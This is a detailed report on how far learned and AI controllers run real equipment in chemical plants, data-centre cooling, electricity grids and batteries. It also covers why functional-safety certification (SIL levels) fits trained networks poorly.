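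Phaidra's most substantial public example is a Merck vaccine factory in Pennsylvania. According to Gao, Phaidra's software had been controlling the factory's cooling autonomously for over two years at the time of the interview. The factory has four linked plants with a combined cooling capacity of 62,000 tons of refrigeration, or about 218 megawatts. Merck reported a 16 per cent energy saving from the first trial, which took place at one of those plants. The software sends decisions such as pump speeds to the existing control system, which carries them out. Gao thinks fixed logic should keep handling about 90 per cent of a plant's control, including how fast each valve opens.

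A supplier's customer list is weak evidence of how many sites run in closed loop. Phaidra's *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure* lists CoreWeave, Nvidia, AirTrunk and Aligned Data Centers among the companies that have deployed its products. But Aligned's deployment, announced in September 2026, uses a tool that analyses sensor data and alerts human operators. Phaidra also advertises a 30 per cent reduction in cooling costs and a 25 per cent gain in energy efficiency "in production environments", but doesn't name the sites or the baseline.

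Li Hui's company, DeepCtrls (深度智控), ran the 17-day test at an internet firm's data centre that the first section described. Its first pilot was in 2019 at a national supercomputing centre, according to 经济参考报. The internet firm had asked for an improvement of at least 10 per cent, and invested in DeepCtrls after the test comfortably beat that target. DeepCtrls has since worked for semiconductor plants and large computing centres, and in 2024 it expanded to Southeast Asia and then the Middle East. In September 2026 it announced a funding round of several hundred million yuan that included the oil company Saudi Aramco.

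All of this is DeepCtrls' own account. Li says that many of the company's investors began as customers, which suggests that the product impressed people who had used it, but investing also gave them a financial interest in its reputation. The article does not report how many sites are under closed-loop control or how long any of them has run. In 2025 DeepCtrls launched standardised products for smaller systems and individual machines. If these work without custom modelling, they would lower the cost per site that holds back learned control in ordinary buildings.

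### Two valves in Yokkaichi

The learned controller with the longest well-documented service is at an ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from other hydrocarbons in a distillation column. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) reports a talk about the project by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa, the Japanese automation company that supplied the AI, ran the conference where Sakura spoke and sponsored the coverage.

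Before the project, operators adjusted two valves on the column by hand about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level steady and the product within specification, while using as much waste heat as possible to reduce the column's need for steam. Rain or snow could upset this balance by suddenly changing the air temperature. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say they had tried and failed to automate the valves with their existing control system and with advanced process control, the industry's name for model-based methods such as MPC. Sakura's team chose the column for that reason, and did not want to replace conventional control where it already worked well.

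The project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the controller in it. They then compared the controller's decisions with past operating records, including what it would have done when problems occurred. Next they connected it to live data and asked experienced operators whether its instructions made sense. If the engineers could not explain its behaviour, or saw no clear energy benefit, they went back to training it.

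For six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommended settings and typed in the ones they accepted. The controller had only level 1 authority, but engineers could see how the real column responded to those settings, which shadow mode cannot show.

The controller took over both valves on 17 January 2022 and ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Operators would have made more than 3,000 rounds of adjustments by hand in that time. The controller had level 3 authority, because it set the valve openings directly. Fixed rules limited its commands, the plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could stop it and return to conventional operation. Several operators phoned during the run to ask if they could switch back, because the AI was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

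### How the algorithm learns

The controller uses Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), a reinforcement learning algorithm that Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed in 2018. Each part of the name refers to a way of making learning more manageable.

Dynamic policy programming changes the policy gradually. In simplified form, each round of training multiplies the old probability of an action by a factor that grows with its estimated value, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

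new π(a | s) ∝ old π(a | s) × exp(η × Q(s, a))

The number η sets the size of the step. Suppose two valve settings are equally likely, and the latest estimate is 10 points higher for one. A method that always follows its latest estimate would switch to that setting completely. With η = 0.1, the setting becomes *e* (about 2.7) times as likely as the other, so its probability rises from 50 to 73 per cent. If the estimate was wrong, later rounds can correct it before the policy has moved far. This gives some protection against the overestimated values that cause problems in many RL methods.

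The kernel is a formula for how similar two situations are. The algorithm uses it to estimate the value of an action in a new situation from similar past ones, giving the closest the most weight. Such methods can learn from fewer examples than a large neural network, but they become slow when there are very many examples.

"Factorial" means that the algorithm divides the choice of action into parts, such as one for each valve. Ten valves with ten settings each have 10 billion combinations, but choosing each valve's setting separately leaves only 100 settings to consider. With two valves, the reduction at Yokkaichi was small, from 100 combinations to 20 settings. The method's designers intended it for larger problems and first applied it to a simulated vinyl acetate plant.

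People choose the goal that FKDPP pursues. In Yokogawa (2023), Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute calls the design of the reward function the key to reinforcement learning and recommends building knowledge of process control into it. The companies' announcements do not give the reward formula, so an outsider cannot tell how many extra tonnes of steam the controller would use to keep a liquid level steadier, though somebody at Yokogawa or ENEOS Materials must have decided this.

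### Four years on one column

After the 35-day run, the plant shut down for scheduled maintenance, and the controller restarted afterward. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023, after almost a year of further testing in which the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C. By 2026 it had operated for more than four years, and Sakura reported no problems related to the model.

Long service is much better evidence of reliability than a short trial. If problems occur at random and none appears in 35 days, the rate could be as high as one every 12 days, at 95 per cent confidence. After four years without one, the upper limit falls to about one every 16 months. This calculation relies on Sakura's statement, but "problems related to the model" could exclude failed sensors, lost connections and occasions when an operator stepped in as a precaution, all of which affect how well the whole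 installation works.

The best-known result is a 40 per cent reduction in steam, but according to a footnote in Yokogawa's 2023 announcement, this is relative to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If the column also uses steam for other purposes, its total consumption fell by less than 40 per cent. The baseline was manual control, and operators could not adjust two valves together every few minutes all day and night. The figure therefore shows how much a plant can gain by automating a difficult manual task, but it is not evidence that RL would beat a working MPC. The measured trials on cooling and heating systems give little reason to expect that it would.

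Yokogawa has given conflicting accounts of how much upkeep the controller needed. In its 2023 announcement, the company stressed that the same model remained in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. It later described a new, more stable version that began work in April 2022, after the scheduled shutdown. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns, or the new version may have been a minor revision. The discrepancy matters because needing expert attention after every shutdown would make a controller much more expensive to own.

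The controller kept the liquid within about 5 per cent of its target level, and plant staff were building a new model to bring that down to 2 per cent. They planned to return to the current model if the new one failed. Having a proven learned controller to fall back on makes trying a new one less risky.

### Beyond Yokkaichi

Judging by public statements, AI control has spread slowly from this column to other units. In 2022 the plant's owner at the time, JSR, said it would expand the operations under AI control. In 2023 ENEOS Materials said it would look into other processes and plants, and staff later said they hoped to control a polymerisation unit downstream of the column next. Sakura's 2026 talk was still about the original column. Other units may have followed without publicity, but a company with a proven controller and several years to copy it would normally have at least one more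 success to announce.

Chemical plants have many control points that learned control could take over. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry*, Hiroshi Tanoguchi, a Yokogawa vice president, says many customers believe that 50 to 70 per cent of their control points can run without manual intervention. Tanoguchi adds that no accurate survey exists. If the customers are right, 30 to 50 per cent still need people, and some of those resemble the two valves at Yokkaichi. In February 2023, Yokogawa began selling a simpler version of FKDPP that runs on small local controllers. Yokogawa says that people without AI expertise can set it up.

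Yokogawa has also used FKDPP to save energy in its own semiconductor factory. This may be the closest of these industrial cases to a learned objective. Tanoguchi explains that energy efficiency was hard to measure because electricity use depended on temperature and on how busy the factory was. Engineers used a separate AI tool to analyse the problem and create an energy-saving indicator for each heater and cooler, then gave these indicators to FKDPP as its targets. People still chose the goal of saving energy, but software helped define how to measure it, much as a trained network estimated the risk of a tear in the DIII-D fusion experiments. If an indicator is wrong, the controller could meet its targets while wasting electricity.

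Other chemical companies use learned models only to advise operators. In November 2026, Evonik described COMPAS, a system its Oxeno business uses at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. Engineers simulated more than a million operating conditions and trained networks to reproduce the results, so calculations that once took hours now take seconds. One application is producing 1-butene, which, like producing butadiene at Yokkaichi, requires separating very similar hydrocarbons. The software shows its recommendation on a dashboard, and an operator decides whether to follow it. In the first applications, steam use per unit of product fell by around 6 per cent, and the team expects a reduction of 9 to 18 per cent in the long term.

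COMPAS is fast enough to run in closed loop, so speed is not why a person is still involved. Evonik's plants and baseline were different from those at Yokkaichi, so its modest saving does not show that advice is worth less than control. Plants like these could move to level 2 fairly quickly if their managers wanted to, because the expensive modelling is already complete, but the article does not mention any plan to do so.

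### Known sites and unknown ones

Five installations have a reasonably specific public claim to closed-loop use outside a short trial:

| Site | In closed loop | What the software sets | Level | A learned controller? | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, several data centres | By 2018 | Cooling equipment | 2, possibly 3 | No, a learned model with an optimiser | The operator |
| Meta, one region at first | From 2021 | Airflow target | 2 | Yes | The operator |
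| ENEOS Materials, Yokkaichi | From January 2022 | Two valves | 3 | Yes | The operator and the supplier |
| Yokogawa, semiconductor factory | By 2023 | Heaters and coolers | Unclear | Yes | The supplier, which owns the factory |
| Merck, Pennsylvania | Over two years when reported | Cooling plants | 2 | Unclear | The supplier |

Yokkaichi is the strongest entry because a named manager at the operating company has described the controller's service in detail, though at the supplier's event. It meets the test for a first year of routine use in a chemical plant. Meta's system probably meets the same test for data centres, although the company called its first site a pilot and did not report what share of hours the policy was in control. It is unclear whether the Merck system contains a trained policy, because Gao describes RL as constrained optimisation. DeepCtrls is missing because its public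 account does not name a site with a record of continuous service.

The table is a minimum because it does not cover refineries, gas processing or water treatment, where suppliers also sell optimising software, and it leaves out companies that treat their control methods as trade secrets. Rawat finds that field applications of RL are rare outside games, robotics and language models, and that few are adequately documented. Ullah and colleagues conclude that evidence from deployed cooling systems has not kept pace with the development of algorithms. Both findings are consistent with either very few working sites or several hundred unreported ones.

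Failures are even harder to count, because a supplier has no reason to advertise a customer who switched its product off, and a plant manager has little reason to announce an abandoned project. In a hypothetical example, 30 of every 100 installations succeed, and companies publicise half of the successes but only 2 per cent of the failures. The public would hear of 15 successes and one or two failures, so about nine in ten published cases would be successes even though most installations had failed.

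Records of when learned controllers were switched off would be more informative than another headline saving. Google's system has included an automatic return to conventional control since 2018, and Yokkaichi's operators can stop their AI at any time. Neither company has published a log of how often the learned system was switched off over the years, why, and for how long. With such logs from even a dozen sites, insurers and other plant owners could estimate how often a learned controller needs its fallback.

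## What grid operators allow AI to do

Electricity transmission grid operators use AI mainly to forecast, read documents and interpret alarms. People still decide when to switch a line, and optimisers with written objectives still set each power station's output. Learned software has more control at the edge of the grid, where it helps run batteries and other equipment that the grid operator does not own.

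PJM, a regional transmission organisation (RTO), is the largest grid operator in the United States. After a conference on AI in October 2026, its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), wrote in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, "We’re not talking about autonomous operation of the grid." But Khan does expect AI to play a major role in giving operators better information and more time.

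### Why a grid leaves little room for error

A cooling plant can run slightly warm while its staff look for a fault. A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generation has to match demand at every moment. When a power station fails, the remaining generators make up the difference from the energy of their own rotation. They slow down, and the frequency of the whole grid falls at a rate of roughly

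f₀ × ΔP ÷ (2 × H × S)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the missing power and S is the total capacity of the running generators. H is their inertia, the number of seconds for which their rotation alone could supply that capacity. If a hypothetical 60-hertz grid with 60 gigawatts of generators running and H = 4 seconds loses a 1.2-gigawatt station, the frequency initially falls by 0.15 hertz per second. If relays begin cutting off customers at 59.3 hertz, the other generators have less than five seconds to respond. They respond automatically, using simple local rules. Grid operators therefore already let automation act without human approval, as fusion researchers do, but grid operators rely on automation that engineers can analyse.

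The grid must also keep working after the loss of any one element. Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, carry power into a city. An optimiser that accounted only for present conditions could send 300 megawatts through them. But if one line failed, the other two would have to carry 150 each, and their protection might disconnect them as well. The safe total is 200 megawatts, so a third of the capacity must go unused on an ordinary day. A controller that learned mostly from ordinary days would have many examples of this margin limiting the power delivered, but almost none of it preventing further failures.

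Checking every possible loss takes a lot of computing. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of the western North American grid with 19,268 branches and 3,526 generating units, which makes 22,794 possible single losses and about 260 million possible pairs. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) gives a rate of 1,000 scenarios per half-hour for automated outage studies. At that rate, checking the single losses alone would take more than 11 hours. Control rooms use faster approximations and concentrate on the losses that matter most.

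Finally, a mistake on one company's lines can cut off another company's customers. Choi and colleagues count about 140 primary and backup transmission control centres in the United States. These centres process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds and have to coordinate with power stations, line owners and neighbouring grids. No single company bears all the risk of an experiment on a shared grid, whereas ENEOS Materials, a chemical company, could decide to risk its own distillation column.

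### What operators use today

In November 2024, Choi and colleagues wrote that control room decisions had historically been the sole responsibility of the operators. Many utilities had tried machine learning for forecasting and maintenance, while others had avoided it because of the expertise and computing it needed. *Insights from PJM Interconnection’s Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concluded that AI's potential "will not be fully realized overnight".

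The most detailed inventory comes from ERCOT, which manages about 90 per cent of the electricity demand in Texas. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two learned forecasting tools in use. One predicts how much energy the state's batteries hold, and the other predicts the demand of large customers that can vary their consumption. Both forecast up to a week ahead and update hourly. A third tool, then in development, looks for errors behind unusual market prices.

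ERCOT lists 14 more applications that it might pursue. Ten concern forecasting or estimating how loads behave, two concern detecting oscillations or faulty data, and one would predict which proposed power stations developers will build. Only one concerns real-time optimisation, and it would speed up a calculation so that staff can study more cases. None would put a learned policy in charge of equipment. ERCOT separately suggests that language models could recommend emergency actions to operators, including cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid.

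| Use | Organisation | Stage when described | Who or what acts on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting battery charge and flexible demand | ERCOT | In use, 2025 | Staff |
| Finding errors behind unusual prices | ERCOT | In development, 2025 | Market staff |
| Reviewing applications to connect power stations | PJM | In use, 2026 | Planning staff |
| Sorting through reports of equipment outages | California's grid operator, CAISO | Pilot, 2025 | Operators |
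| Predicting transformer failures | Entergy Louisiana | In use, 2025 | Repair crews and automatic switching |

Only the Entergy project appears to give AI more than level 1 authority. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory assessment, presents it as a successful example of closed-loop optimisation. Entergy's software uses smart meter data to predict which distribution transformers are close to failure. The assessment credits the software with preventing 536 outages and more than 48,000 outage minutes, or about 90 minutes per outage.

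However, their account combines two different activities. Replacing a transformer before it fails requires a crew, so the prediction is advice. Rerouting power around a fault can be automatic, but utilities have long done this with fixed rules, and the assessment does not establish that a trained model chooses the switches. The number of prevented outages is also an estimate, because nobody can observe whether a replaced transformer would have failed.

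Stewart and colleagues describe RL for grid control more generally as a subject of study, with applications such as battery dispatch and network switching. They recommend a fallback and manual control for actions with serious consequences, and accept more automation for harmless tasks such as customers' energy reports. They also report that in places such as California, a model that detects a high risk of wildfire can trigger a system that cuts power to a line or changes its protection settings. If a trained model did this without a person's approval, it would be performing a safety function at level 4, with much more authority than in their other examples. They do not identify a utility that allows this.

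### How a forecast can move a power station

A forecast can affect equipment even when the forecasting model has no authority to command anything. About every five minutes, ERCOT runs a program called security-constrained economic dispatch, which chooses an output pᵢ for each generator *i*. In simplified form, it solves

minimise Σ cᵢpᵢ, subject to Σ pᵢ = D and every line staying within its limits

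where cᵢ is the price the generator's owner asks and D is the demand to meet. The resulting instructions go to the power stations without an operator approving each one. Dispatch is therefore already a closed loop, with a written objective and an ordinary optimiser.

Anyone who supplies the demand forecast, D, influences the result. Santee Cooper, a public utility in South Carolina, is adopting a Google weather model. Its finance chief, Tami Wilson, says in Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector* that a one-degree error in the temperature forecast can shift demand by about 100 megawatts. Buying emergency power to cover a shortfall can cost up to 100,000 dollars an hour, which would be 1,000 dollars per megawatt-hour for a 100-megawatt shortfall. A learned forecast with a systematic error could therefore cost customers a lot of money even if the model doesn't control any equipment.

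Most of the pricing anomalies ERCOT analysed came from erroneous data entering its dispatch program, and some could remain undetected for over six months. According to ERCOT, its two learned forecasting tools send their output to a web page for staff rather than to the dispatch program, which gives staff a chance to question it.

Learned models could also take over part of the optimisation. Stewart and colleagues describe neural networks that approximate the results of slow power-flow calculations, and hybrid designs in which a physics-based check accepts or rejects a network's proposed action. Such a check helps protect equipment, but it can pass a safe action that costs customers more than necessary. If the cheapest safe dispatch costs 500,000 dollars an hour, the check would still accept a safe one costing 510,000. A 2 per cent error every hour would add up to almost 88 million dollars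 over a year. Operators could catch such errors by running the full calculation on a sample of cases.

### Language-model assistants in the control room

Researchers designed the first control-room assistants for moments when operators have too much to read. Choi and colleagues estimate that the Texas winter storm of 2021 could have produced more than 100,000 alarms a day, or more than one per second, compared with about 1,000 on an average day. The same few failures would have caused many of them. Utilities had been asking software suppliers to solve this problem for over a decade, without much progress.

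The best-documented assistant is eGridGPT, from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), now the National Laboratory of the Rockies. NREL describes it as the first research effort to apply large language models to decision-making in the grid control room. An operator types a question, and a coordinating program selects existing tools to answer it. If the operator asks how the grid would respond to a sudden fault, the program can write code that collects the data and runs the right simulation. If the simulation shows outages spreading, the program can write more code to test whether changing generators' output or switching a line would stop them. It runs these tests on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid that starts from live measurements. eGridGPT then gives the operator a recommendation.

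A newer tool from the laboratory, SEA-IT, focuses on alarms. In Kroposki's example, it detects that many substations have stopped reporting. It prompts the operator for a yes or no on restarting the data link, then on rerunning the power-flow calculation, and then on changing the generators' output. The tool also warns that an energy emergency may be approaching, lists the reasons for the warning and finds the official procedure.

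This is level 1 authority, and the developers describe it that way. A 2024 NREL slide reads "Final Decision Belongs to Operator, Not AI". OATI, the software company that supplies the assistant in CAISO's pilot, also promises in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that the operator keeps final authority.

How much authority operators have in practice will depend on how many questions they must answer. Suppose an assistant turned every 100 alarms into one yes-or-no prompt. On a day with 100,000 alarms, the operators would still face 1,000 prompts, or one every 86 seconds. They could not investigate each one properly, and approving them might become a habit. Fewer prompts would give them more time for each, but the software would then decide more questions without them.

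Kroposki's laboratory next plans to automate the coordination between eGridGPT and the digital twin, which would automate more studies but not necessarily switching. Kroposki's list of future control-room functions goes further and includes automation "especially in emergency condition". Operators most need help in emergencies, but that is also when a learned system is furthest from its training data. In the 2021 storm, demand in Texas reached 69 gigawatts, above the 67 gigawatts that Kroposki gives as an extreme winter peak. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that most machine-learning forecasts perform poorly in extreme weather, though they hope generative models can help by producing realistic examples of rare events.

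Security rules also limit these assistants. Kroposki notes that the critical-infrastructure standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) currently rule out cloud services, so the laboratory wants eGridGPT to run on the operator's own computers, even a laptop. ERCOT says only that the ability to use the cloud is limited, and that NERC may need to revise some definitions. Either way, control rooms can't simply connect to the strongest commercial models, most of which run in their developers' data centres. They have to use models they can download, which are usually some months behind.

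### Where an assistant's goals come from

Unlike an ordinary dispatch program, an assistant such as eGridGPT has no single cost formula that an engineer can read. Its aims come partly from the general training of its language model, partly from the operator's request, and partly from the material the laboratory adds, including reliability standards and operators' notes. An assistant that learns from those notes could pick up the operators' priorities along with their knowledge. For instance, if the operators tended to protect one industrial customer during power shortages, the assistant might recommend doing the same, even though nobody had written that preference down.

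The digital twin can show whether a recommended plan leaves a line overloaded, but somebody has to give it a criterion before it can compare cutting off a steelworks with cutting off a suburb.

A case study by Choi and colleagues comes even closer to a learned objective. They gave several language-model agents different roles in planning how households should reduce electricity use at peak times. A utility agent had to keep demand below a threshold, a market agent tried to increase customers' savings, and a consumer agent rejected changes that would cause significant discomfort. Another agent looked for flaws in the plan. The threshold was explicit, but the agents had to work out for themselves how much discomfort a given saving justified. The agents agreed on a plan that met the threshold. As in the Japanese office where a language model set the temperature, the models largely determined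 the balance, but this was a planning exercise in which they did not control any household's heating.

For now, a human operator must approve an AI system's recommendations before they affect grid equipment. Transmission operators have not announced plans to remove this requirement, so learned objectives seem likely to influence grid decisions as advice for years before they control anything directly.

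### New York asks for an inventory

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry into the use of AI by the state's electricity, gas and water utilities. In its order, the commission acknowledged that it could not yet tell how much AI the utilities use, or for what, Utility Dive reports. The commission was only starting to collect information, although Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, and other journalists called the inquiry an audit.

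The order requires each utility to submit a complete list of its AI uses, along with its policies for managing them. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities must report twice a year and identify the kind of model, such as classical machine learning or generative AI. The first filings were due within 60 days, by mid-November.

The uses already known are modest. Consolidated Edison mentioned customer service, inspections and finding equipment problems early. The commission pointed to National Grid's software that finds spare capacity for large customers, and to the New York Power Authority's analysis of drone images of vegetation. None of these involves controlling the grid.

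The inventory could become the best public evidence on the subject, but a model's type is a poor guide to its risk. A small classical model that opens a switch matters much more than a generative model that drafts letters. If the commission also asks who acts on each system's output, its twice-yearly reports could show the first systems moving from advice to control.

Much of this software will probably arrive inside products that utilities buy. Stewart and colleagues observe that smaller utilities tend to rely on outside suppliers and lack the bargaining power to have products changed. The equipment company Itron, for example, is adding Nvidia processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices at the edge of the grid, and one possible use is voltage optimisation. A utility could therefore acquire a learned controller in a routine upgrade without intending to.

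### Possible exceptions in China and Europe

The main evidence against this cautious picture comes from Jiangsu province in China. A research institute of State Grid, China's largest grid company, developed an RL system called Grid Mind to control voltage. Diao, Shi and colleagues described a related prototype in *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-Time Power Grid Operation and Control* (2020). The prototype ran in the control centre of State Grid's Jiangsu company and exchanged data with the centre's software every five minutes. Its policy calculated settings in less than a second. Its written objective was to keep voltages within limits and reduce the energy lost in the lines.

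This learned controller got much closer to a transmission grid than anything in the American documents. But the published evidence for its performance came from calculations on snapshots of the real grid. They show that the settings would have worked in a model of the grid, not that the software sent them to equipment without an operator's approval. State Grid may have gone further since then. Voltage would be a sensible place to start, because operators can restrict each setting to a narrow range.

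The French transmission operator RTE has taken a more open approach with its Learning to Run a Power Network competitions. Entrants submit software that keeps a simulated grid running, often by changing how lines connect inside substations. A substation with ten connections and two busbars (the metal bars that join them) has 512 possible arrangements. Twenty such substations have about 10⁵⁴ combinations, far too many to check one by one. Entries using reinforcement learning have done well, often by combining it with conventional search and hand-written rules. The software acts in a closed loop, but only in a simulator. The 2021 competition also let the software warn an imaginary human operator when it predicted that it would fail, which suggests RTE was preparing to assist operators more than to replace them.

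Grid operators have tried this kind of advice in real control rooms. The Dutch and German operator TenneT developed a tool called GridOptions that suggests new connections a day ahead to relieve overloaded lines. It searches for good combinations and leaves the choice to the operators, so it is closer to an optimiser at level 1 than to a learned controller.

### Batteries and data centres at the edge

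Automatic decisions have become routine for batteries. Tesla's Autobidder software, which has traded for the large Hornsdale battery in South Australia, runs in closed loop. It forecasts prices, submits offers to the market and controls charging without a person approving each trade. Tesla describes it as a combination of machine learning and optimisation. Going by the public description, it uses a learned forecast inside an optimiser with an objective written by people.

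The weights in that objective matter, as they do for a chiller. Suppose a battery returns 85 per cent of the energy it takes in, and that each megawatt-hour of charging causes 25 dollars of wear. Buying at 20 dollars and selling at 90 earns

0.85 × 90 − 20 − 25 = 31.50 dollars

for each megawatt-hour bought. If the selling price is only 40 dollars, the same trade loses 11 dollars. Software that ignored wear would record a profit of 14 dollars and make the trade, gradually using up the battery for nothing.

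A bad trade mostly hurts the battery's owner, which helps explain why owners can automate sooner than grid operators. The risk to everyone else grows when many batteries act alike. If 100 batteries of 10 megawatts each switched from full charging to full discharging at once, the grid's balance would shift by 2 gigawatts, more than the loss of the power station in the earlier example. A market operator can limit this for large batteries because its dispatch program sets their output. Small home batteries are harder to detect, and one of ERCOT's potential uses of machine learning is to identify them from a drop in a substation's load when prices rise.

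Virtual power plants, which coordinate many small devices as if they were one power station, raise the same issue, as do data centres that reduce their consumption on request. Emerald AI sells software that adjusts a data centre's computing, cooling and batteries when a utility requests a reduction. The utility sets the maximum reduction, notice period and duration in advance, while the data centre sets minimum levels that protect its essential work. Mansi Shah, the company's head of product, told Utility Dive that utilities "retain full dispatch authority", meaning that they decide whether a reduction is needed and the software controls only how it is delivered.

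| Case | Closed loop on real equipment? | Learned or optimised? |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage control in Jiangsu | Not established | Learned policy with a written reward |
| Learning to Run a Power Network | No, simulator only | Both, often combined |
| TenneT's GridOptions | No, advice to operators | Mainly optimised |
| Tesla's Autobidder | Yes | Learned forecasts, optimised trading |
| Emerald AI | Yes, within agreed limits | Optimised, by the company's description |

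No transmission operator in this evidence has clearly used a learned controller routinely for a year. State Grid is the most likely to have done so without announcing it. Elsewhere, learned control will probably reach transmission grids first through narrow tasks such as voltage control, where a conventional program can check every setting. Battery owners could adopt it sooner, because they do not need a grid operator's permission to replace an optimiser with a trained policy, as long as the battery still follows its dispatch instructions. Grid operators could then have to manage the combined behaviour of many learned controllers before they install any of their own.

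## Safety certification

Owners can largely decide for themselves whether to let a learned controller run their batteries or valves. But before a device can be used to protect people from an explosion, an assessor usually has to accept evidence that it will work when needed. The rules for that evidence come from functional safety, the part of safety that depends on automatic protection. They readily allow a learned controller to run equipment that a certified system protects, but almost never allow a learned component to provide the protection.

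### What a safety integrity level requires

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the general standard, IEC 61508, and a version for refineries, chemical works and similar plants, IEC 61511. Under both, engineers estimate how often a hazard would cause an accident without a particular protective function. They compare this rate with the rate the company will tolerate, and the difference determines the function's safety integrity level (SIL). SILs measure reliability and are unrelated to the four levels of authority.

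In a hypothetical reactor, the ordinary controls let the pressure reach its limit once in ten years. If the company will tolerate a burst vessel no more than once in 2,000 years, the interlock may fail on at most one demand in 200, which puts it in SIL 2.

| | Dangerous failures per hour | Share of demands on which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 to 10% |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 0.1 to 1% |
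| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0.01 to 0.1% |
| SIL 4 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 0.001 to 0.01% |

The hourly rates apply to functions that act continuously or more than once a year, and the percentages to functions that act less often. Only dangerous failures count, meaning those that leave the protection unable to act. An unnecessary shutdown does not count against the SIL, even if it causes a large loss of production.

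### Why a trained network fits badly

Engineers can measure how fast relays and valves wear out, but software fails because of errors that are present from the first day and take effect only under certain conditions. IEC 61508 therefore focuses mainly on how people develop software. Developers write down everything the program must do, trace each requirement to a part of the design and each part of the design to a test, and use stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). The 2010 edition marks the use of artificial intelligence to correct faults as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards.

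A trained network has no complete specification. If a company wanted a network to cut the feed when a runaway reaction begins, it could supply thousands of recorded and simulated examples, but these would not define what the network should do in a situation unlike any of them. A conventional rule might also be wrong in that situation, but an assessor could read it to find out what it does. Nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights in a network. Testing every branch of a program is a standard check on ordinary code, but it shows little about a network, which runs almost the same arithmetic for every input.

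Changes to a learned network are also harder to contain. An engineer who lowers a trip limit from 175 to 170 °C alters one number and can list what depends on it, whereas retraining alters most of the network's weights. Correcting one mistake can therefore change how the network responds to conditions it used to handle well. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that AI systems may not meet the rigorous safety standards of industrial plants, and that companies may struggle to produce the audit trail regulators want. They consider it an open question whether tools for explaining a network's decisions are adequate for this work.

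### How long a clean record would have to be

An owner might hope that years of trouble-free service could make up for the missing design evidence. If dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ T

The ENEOS Materials column has run for about four years, or 35,040 hours, without a failure. The upper bound on its failure rate is therefore 3 ÷ 35,040, or about 8.6 in 100,000 per hour. Even SIL 1, the lowest safety level, requires a rate below 1 in 100,000 per hour, so the record is too short by a factor of nearly nine.

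| | Clean running time needed at one site | Identical sites needed to show it in four years |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 34 years | 9 |
| SIL 2 | 342 years | 86 |
| SIL 3 | 3,420 years | About 860 |
| SIL 4 | 34,200 years | About 8,600 |

A single dangerous failure along the way would raise the time for SIL 2 from 342 years to about 540.

Adding up the operating hours of nine sites, or of 86, is valid only if the sites are alike in everything that could cause a failure. They need the same network with the same weights, equivalent sensors and valves, and similar raw materials, weather and maintenance. Somebody also has to record every dangerous failure, including those the fallback caught. And the failures have to be independent. If all 86 sites are in one region, they go through the same four winters, and a fault that appears only in exceptional cold could stay hidden at every site and then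 cause failures at many of them on the same night.

Retraining complicates the count of operating hours. Engineers retrained the networks daily in the two chiller-plant trials. If the count restarted with each new set of weights, no version would accumulate more than 24 hours, and the bound would be one failure every eight hours. An assessor could instead count hours for the retraining procedure as a whole, provided that each version passed the same fixed checks before use. The record would then describe the average version, and the current one could be worse.

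Companies build data centres and grid batteries to repeated designs, so these sites are the closest to identical. Chemical plants are mostly one-offs, and they need certified protection far more.

Evidence for a safety function that rarely acts has to come from demands, the occasions when it must act, instead of hours of operation. Showing that it fails on fewer than 1 per cent of demands, as SIL 2 requires, takes about 300 demands without a failure. An interlock that acts once in ten years would take 3,000 years to reach that number. Engineers can stage demands, and a pressure switch responds to a staged pressure much as it does to a real one, but a neural network reading 40 sensors might respond differently if the test left out some detail of a real emergency.

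Conventional safety systems rarely have such records either. Their assessors rely on measured failure rates for the hardware and on the development process for the software, and a network has no such development process.

### Certified limits around an uncertified controller

Engineers usually avoid the problem by leaving the learned controller uncertified and certifying the systems around it. The standards already allow this because they were written on the assumption that ordinary controls will fail. Under IEC 61511, a company that has not built its control system to the safety standard must assume at least one dangerous failure every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The PID loops and model predictive control in most plants have no safety integrity level (SIL), so a learned controller can replace them without one.

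The argument for safety then rests on a product of two numbers:

accident rate = rate of dangerous demands × chance that the protection fails on demand

At levels 2 and 3, the learned controller affects the first number, while certified equipment determines the second. At level 4, the learned component determines the second number, and an assessor has no conventional evidence for it.

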